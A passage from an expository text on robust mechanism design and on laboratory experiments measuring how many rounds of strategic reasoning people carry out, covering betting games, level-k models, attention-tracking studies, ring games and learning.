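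This argument requires the truth to be strictly better than a lie, so Kunimoto and colleagues add a lottery. With a small probability ε, the buyer instead receives the object with a probability equal to his reported value r, and pays r²/2 whether or not he receives it. If his true value is v, his expected payoff is rv − r²/2, which is highest when r equals v. A similar lottery gives the seller a strict reason to be truthful. These lotteries make the result only approximately efficient, but ε can be as small as the planner likes.

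The mechanism works because the traders can be wrong about each other. Both may expect to get their favorite rule, though at most one will. If they share a prior under which there may be gains from trade, the game has no Bayesian equilibrium, because either trader could always get closer to their own favorite rule by choosing a number closer to 1.

### Objections to the mechanisms

Economists have long criticized *integer games*, in which the person who names the highest whole number chooses the outcome, so people who disagree always want to name a higher one. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux call these games unappealing. Kunimoto and colleagues describe their own mechanisms as well behaved because a participant has a best reply whenever they are certain what each type of every other participant will do. But they note that integer games also have this property.

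In a second mechanism, every conjecture has a best reply. To use it for the trading problem, however, the planner must also accept rules under which the object always changes hands at a price of 0 or 1, even if the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's value. The mechanism also needs a second stage in which one trader may be chosen at random to dictate the rule.

Accepting more outcomes doesn't solve the problem of interdependent values either. Kunimoto and colleagues' sufficient condition requires each type to have a strict reason to tell the truth whatever the others know and report. In the public-good example with γ = 0.3, a person values each unit at 0.74 if her signal is 0.5 and the others' signals add up to 0.8, or if her signal is 0.56 and the others' add up to 0.6. Her preferences are identical in the two cases, so no rule can make her strictly prefer a different report in each.

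Robust implementation of a single rule also requires demanding conditions. When people's signals have several dimensions, ex post incentive compatibility is usually impossible. Bergemann and Morris reply that there are important exceptions, such as a symmetric version of the public-good problem with two goods and two signals per person. In that case, truth-telling is the only survivor if each person's own signals matter more to them in total than the other person's do.

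Even with private values, the truth must be strictly better than every lie. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) considers full implementation too restrictive in such settings if the participants need not share a prior. A second-price auction fails the strict test because a small lie usually changes neither the winner nor the price. For auctions, Bergemann and Morris address this by using a lottery to allocate the object with a small probability, giving each bidder a chance of winning that rises with her report. This suits a seller who can tolerate a small risk of the wrong result, but it doesn't help if the rule must be followed exactly.

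The other main objection is that people may not carry out enough rounds of reasoning. In the public-good example with γ = 0.3, suppose all three signals are 0.5, so that the best amount is 2.4. If everyone stops after three rounds, reports may still be 0.216 too high, and the planner may provide 3.4. It takes ten rounds to bring the possible error in reports below 0.01, or 44 rounds if γ = 0.45.

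Ollár and Penta's payments can avoid this difficulty if the planner knows enough about beliefs, as in the example where one round was sufficient. If she knows only that the signals have the same average, some dependence between reports may remain, and she has to decide how to distribute it. *Efficient Full Implementation via Transfers* (Ollár and Penta, 2022) shows that when people are equally sensitive to the others' signals in total, spreading the dependence evenly best limits the effect of mistakes. If everyone's best report depended mainly on one person's, a mistake by that person would distort everyone else's report.

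## How many rounds people carry out in experiments

In the public-good example, people needed ten rounds of elimination to bring their reports within 0.01 of the truth. Laboratory experiments give an idea of how many rounds real people carry out. Experimenters choose the payoffs and control what each subject knows, so they can design a game that elimination solves in a known number of rounds and see where subjects' choices depart from the solution.

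### Bets that nobody should accept

Betting games are useful for measuring how many rounds of elimination people carry out because each further round settles the choice of one more type. Doron Sonsino, Ido Erev and Sharon Gilat used the game below in 2001, and Ylva Søvik later repeated their experiment. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer ran a version with higher stakes in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (2008).

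Chance picks one of four equally likely states. Player 1 learns only whether the state is in the first pair, A or B, or in the second, C or D. Player 2 learns whether it is A, D, or one of the two in the middle. Both then decide whether to bet. If both do, they receive these amounts in cents:

| State | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 67 | 3 |
| **B** | 7 | 63 |
| **C** | 55 | 15 |
| **D** | 19 | 51 |

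If either declines, each gets 36 on average instead.

Player 2 declines in state A, where a bet would give him only 3. When player 1 learns "A or B", she can therefore expect a bet to go through only in B, where she would get 7, so she declines too. When player 2 learns "B or C", he can then expect a bet to go through only in C, where he would get 15, so he declines. When player 1 learns "C or D", she can then expect a bet to go through only in D, where she would get 19, so she also declines. Only player 2 in state D still wants to bet, but player 1 does not accept.

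As in the envelope game without a fee, no action here is strictly dominated, so the argument removes *weakly* dominated actions. This assumes that players allow for some chance that the other will accept.

Rogers and colleagues had 74 students at two Californian universities play 25 times, with a new random partner each time. Player 2 bet 5.5% of the time in state A and 97% of the time in state D, so nearly everyone carried out the first round. But about 45% bet when their information was "B or C", although three rounds of elimination rule out that bet. Betting was less common with "A or B", where two rounds rule it out. In the original experiment, where each decision involved only about 2.4 US cents, about a fifth of players initially bet even when they were sure to lose.

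### Level-k models

Experimenters often describe such results with a *level-k model*. A level-0 player follows some fixed rule, usually choosing at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on.

In the betting game, a level-1 player thinks that her rival bets at random, so she learns nothing about the state from his willingness to bet. With "A or B", she bets because the average of 67 and 7 is 37, which is more than 36. The averages for "B or C" and "C or D" are also above 36. A level-2 player 1 realizes that player 2 will decline in state A, so she declines with "A or B". Repeating this reasoning at higher levels gives the following pattern.

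| What the player knows | Round that removes betting | Levels above 0 that bet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2: A** | 1 | none |
| **Player 1: A or B** | 2 | 1 |
| **Player 2: B or C** | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| **Player 1: C or D** | 4 | 1, 2 and 3 |

A level-k player stops betting wherever k rounds of elimination rule out betting. But elimination permits any conjecture that has survived so far, while a level-k player has exactly one. For example, a player 2 who has learned "B or C" and believes only that player 1 is rational may expect her to bet with "A or B" and decline with "C or D", and then he bets. He may also expect the reverse, and then he declines. A level-2 player in his position must bet, because he is certain that player 1 bets with either piece of information.

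An experimenter therefore draws different conclusions from the same choice under level-k and under elimination. If a subject declines with "B or C", she is at level 3 or higher under a level-k model. Under elimination, her choice is consistent with any number of rounds, and only a bet would show that she had stopped after at most two rounds. The level-k estimate is more precise because the model includes an assumption about level 0.

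Subjects can also bet for reasons other than stopping early. Given how others played, betting with "B or C" cost less than one cent on average, so a subject who had thought it through might not have cared much. Rogers and colleagues compared two models. In the *cognitive hierarchy* model, a relative of level-k, each player expects a mixture of all lower levels. In the best fit, subjects took about three steps on average. In *quantal response equilibrium*, players correctly predict how often others bet but make mistakes, which are less frequent the more they cost.

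The model with mistakes fitted the betting data better, though it predicted that 13% of players would bet in state A, more than twice the true rate. A combination of the two models fitted best. So if we count steps of reasoning from choices alone, we probably mistake some careless bets for shallow reasoning.

Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues give another reason for caution in *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*. They report high rates of betting in games where betting loses the players money overall, even when a level-1 player would decline, so a low level of reasoning cannot explain why people bet in those games.

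### Which payoffs people look at

If a subject never looks at a number that a round of elimination requires, she cannot have carried out that round. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014) used this idea in *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?* to study a betting game with three equally likely states. They hid each payoff behind a box on the screen, and subjects had to hold down a mouse button over the box to see it.

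Player 1 learns whether the state is C, and player 2 learns whether it is A. The payoffs below are our own, but they require the same reasoning as the paper's main example. Each player gets 10 if either declines.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| **Player 2** | 0 | 30 | 4 |

In state A, player 2 only has to compare 0 with 10. Player 1 with "A or B" also has to look at player 2's payoff in A, to see that player 2 would decline there. Player 2 with "B or C" has to work out whether player 1 would bet with "A or B", which depends on what player 2 would do in state A. So he has to look at his own payoff in a state he knows has not occurred. Few people would look there unless they were reasoning about what player 1 thinks.

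The main experiment had 58 students, who played 40 times with changing partners. After each game they learned the state, the other player's choice and their own payoff. Betting was rational in some games and declining in others, so subjects could not do well by betting just because the experiment was about betting. The table shows how often they made the choice that survives elimination, leaving out cases after round one where averaging one's payoffs leads to the same choice.

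| Rounds needed | Caltech | UCLA |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 99% | 96% |
| **2** | 63% | 48% |
| **3** | 27% | 22% |

Most subjects who faced a three-round problem made the choice that averaging recommends. They were not just guessing, which would have produced that choice only 50% of the time.

Subjects looked at all the payoffs they needed in more than 80% of the two-round problems, but in only 63% of the three-round problems at Caltech and 53% at UCLA. Those who looked at all of them in a three-round problem chose correctly about a third of the time, roughly twice as often as those who did not. Many subjects saw the payoffs they needed but still drew the wrong conclusion or expected others to.

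Brocas and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the subjects into groups, without specifying in advance what kinds of reasoning to look for, and found four groups.

| Share of subjects | Two-round problems: looked and chose correctly | Three-round problems: looked and chose correctly | Three-round problems: missed a needed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12%** | 95% | 58% | 15% |
| **21%** | 73% | 21% | 8% |
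| **31%** | 57% | 15% | 41% |
| **36%** | 18% | 4% | 76% |

The smallest group behaved roughly like level 3 and the largest like level 1. The 31% in the third row came fairly close to level 2. They usually looked at what a two-round problem requires but often missed the payoff in the impossible state. The group in the second row fits no level, because they looked at nearly everything but got most three-round problems wrong.

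### Level-k bidders in auctions

In 2007, Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri applied the level-k model to auctions. In a first-price auction with two bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, a level-0 bidder might bid at random over the same range. A level-1 bidder with value v then thinks that a bid of b wins with probability b, so she maximizes (v − b)b by bidding v/2. A level-2 bidder expects her rival to bid half his value, and her best reply is again v/2, so every level above 0 makes the equilibrium bid.

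Most subjects in this auction bid too much when values are uniform. Iterated elimination allows overbidding but doesn't predict it, and the level-k model rules it out, so neither explains the result.

The level-k model does better when low values are more common. If the chance that the rival's value is below s is the square root of s, the equilibrium bid falls to a third of the bidder's value, because rivals tend to have lower values. A level-1 bidder, who thinks her rival bids at random, continues to bid half her value, which is above equilibrium. Crawford and Iriberri found that the model could explain overbidding in experiments where low values were more common.

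The level-k model also offers an explanation for the winner's curse. A level-1 bidder assumes that other people bid at random, so she thinks she would learn nothing about what they know from winning, and she does not lower her estimate of the object's value when she imagines winning.

Charness and Levin (2007), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, list other possible causes, including cursed beliefs and misunderstanding of the game. They turned a version of the takeover game into a choice that involves no other person, so subjects had no rival whose reasoning they could misjudge. Many subjects still overpaid. They seem to have had trouble thinking through what would be true if their offer were accepted, a difficulty that a model of beliefs about rivals leaves out.

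### Limited ability or doubt about others

A subject who stops after two rounds may be unable to go further, or she may be able to but think the other players won't. This matters for prediction because a subject who doubts her opponents' reasoning might go further against opponents she trusts, while one who has reached her limit would not.

The experiment by Brocas and colleagues shows that doubt can be justified. In three-round problems, so many subjects departed from the equilibrium that following it was usually less profitable. The 12% who reasoned furthest earned less in these problems than any other group, and about what they would have earned by choosing at random.

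Even so, Brocas and colleagues doubt that the other subjects had rightly judged that looking at the needed payoffs was not worth the effort. Twenty new subjects, who played for five times as much money and earned about $100 each, looked at the same payoffs and chose about as well as the earlier subjects. Choices were also similar among 40 subjects who could see all the payoffs without opening boxes. And subjects did not look at fewer of the needed payoffs as they gained experience, as they should have if they were learning that looking was pointless.

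Bayer and Renou (2008), in *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, removed doubt more directly by replacing the other players with computers that never make mistakes. They used the *red hat puzzle*, in which each player wears a red or a white hat and sees every hat but her own. A referee announces that at least one hat is red, then repeatedly asks everyone at once for the color of their own hat. Players may answer "I can't possibly know", and everyone hears the answers before the next question.

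A player who sees no red hat knows at once that hers is red. If she sees one, she has to consider what its wearer sees. If her own hat were white, he would see no red hat and would immediately answer "red". If he answers that he can't know, hers must be red. Each additional red hat she sees adds a step, so a player who sees three needs four steps.

Bayer and Renou told each subject that all the other players were computers that always gave the logically correct answer. Subjects managed two to three steps of reasoning on average, compared with the one to two that experimenters usually find when people play each other. This suggests that people in ordinary games stop early partly because they doubt that the other players will reason correctly, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

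The average combines two groups of subjects. Those who could solve three-step puzzles could generally solve longer ones too, while many others failed as soon as a puzzle required two steps. Doubt about the other players cannot explain these failures.

### Separating the orders of rationality

In 2015, Terri Kneeland found a way to measure, without assuming a particular level-0 rule, how far people reason. In her *ring games*, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the next player's. The last player has a dominant action. Subjects play two such games that differ only in the last player's payoffs, so that a different action is dominant in each.

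The player just before the last should change her action between the two games if she believes the last player is rational. The player before her should change only if she also believes that the next player holds this belief, and so on around the ring. Kneeland assumed that a subject whose reasoning does not reach the last player ignores the difference between the games and chooses the same action in both. By this measure, 93% of subjects were rational, 71% completed at least two rounds, 44% at least three and 22% four.

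Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) adapted these games in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* to distinguish ability from doubt. In their introductory example, one player has the same payoffs in both games, which the table shows.

| Rival's action | Own: a | Own: b | Own: c | Own: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 8 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| **b** | 14 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| **c** | 4 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
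| **d** | 18 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

The rival's payoffs in the two games differ only in how his actions are labeled, so his dominant action is *a* in the first game and *d* in the second. A player who is certain that the rival is rational chooses *b* in the first game and *a* in the second. If she thinks he has no method for choosing, she has no reason to expect him to act differently in the two games, so she makes the same choice in both.

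A third possibility is that she thinks he is probably rational but might follow some other rule, such as picking an action that could pay his lucky number, 6. In the example, under this rule he would pick *c* in the first game and *a* in the second. If she gives the rule a probability of 1/5, her best choice in the first game is *d*, which earns 15.2 on average against 13.2 for *b*, and her best choice in the second is *a*. Her choice changes between the games, but not as elimination predicts. She can evidently reason about how he thinks, but she departs from elimination because she is not certain that he is rational.

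Friedenberg and Kneeland estimate that at least 60% of their subjects departed from common belief in rationality for reasons other than limited ability. These subjects earned more on average than the rest. But the method treats every choice as a best reply to some belief, so a careless choice could be misread as doubt about other players' rationality.

Ring games have known payoffs, so these percentages do not apply directly to games with private information, where a player must also consider what her rival would do if he had different information. The logic of the design still applies, however. In the four-state betting game, for instance, an experimenter could raise player 2's payoff in state A from 3 to 50 and change nothing else. Player 2 would then want to bet in A. If player 1 changed her choice when her information was "A or B", she must have thought about what player 2 would do in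 A, since her own payoffs had not changed.

The economist Healy points out that even a game with known money payoffs can be one of incomplete information, because players do not know how much the others care about things like fairness. When he asked subjects for their preferences and beliefs, he found that about half of those who cooperated in one game were acting rationally. Many others cooperated even though their stated preferences made defecting the dominant action, so they departed from elimination in the first round.

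A person also does not seem to have one fixed number of steps. Georganas, Healy and Weber estimated the same subjects' levels in two families of games, one in which players try to undercut each other and one in which they guess numbers. A subject's level in one family did not predict her level in the other. An analyst who measures how far bidders reason in one game therefore cannot assume that the result holds in another.

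### Reaching the outcome by learning

Players can arrive at the outcome of elimination without doing any of the reasoning. If some players learn from experience to stop choosing a bad action, actions that were worthwhile only against it become unprofitable, and players may learn to drop those next. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* reports that players with enough experience of similar games tend strongly to converge to equilibrium, but that in many applications players have only imperfect precedents or none.

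Experiments on coordination games with noisy signals show how much learning can affect play. In 2004, Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels asked groups of subjects to choose between a safe payment and a risky one that paid only if enough of the group chose it. In some sessions everyone knew the exact state, and both actions survived iterated elimination over a wide range of states. In others each subject saw a private noisy signal of the state, and only one cutoff for switching between the actions survived elimination.

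Subjects behaved much the same whether they knew the state or received private signals. They used cutoffs, which moved in the direction global games theory predicts when the payoffs changed. The cutoffs were closer to the predicted value with private signals, and subjects who knew the state took the risky action somewhat more often. If subjects had been working through the rounds of elimination, the noise should have made much more difference, because elimination cannot start without it. Morris and Shin's shortcut, in which each player treats every share of the others taking the risky action as equally likely, works the same way with and without noise.

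Antonio Cabrales, Rosemarie Nagel and Roc Armenter tested learning more directly in 2007. They used two games with noisy signals, in each of which only one strategy survives elimination. In one game, subjects' choices approached that strategy as they gained experience. In the other, the experimenters had chosen payoffs that they expected to make learning lead away from it, and in some sessions choices had not converged after 50 periods. Results were again similar when subjects knew the payoffs exactly. The difference between the two noisy games is better evidence of learning than of reasoning, because elimination predicts a unique outcome in both.

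People learn slowly in betting games. When Rogers and colleagues allowed the average number of steps in the cognitive hierarchy model to change over time, it started at 2.5 and rose by less than half a step over 25 games. Erev and colleagues found that under some conditions, after 250 trials with feedback, people still bet more often than they would by choosing at random.

The order of the rounds helps to explain this. A player 2 who bets with "B or C" roughly breaks even as long as many opponents bet with "A or B", so his results give him little reason to stop. He can learn from experience to carry out the third round only after others have learned to carry out the second.

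Some people learn much more than others. In the experiment by Brocas and colleagues, the strongest group raised its share of correct, fully informed choices in three-round problems from 40% in the first half to 71% in the second. The group that resembled level 2 improved from 44% to 69% in two-round problems. The other two groups, more than half of all subjects, showed no evidence of learning.

But people can also improve without seeing the results. Bayer and Renou's subjects did better when they faced the same hat puzzles a second time, even if nobody had told them whether their earlier answers were right. Some of what looks like learning in repeated games may therefore be reasoning that people had not finished the first time.
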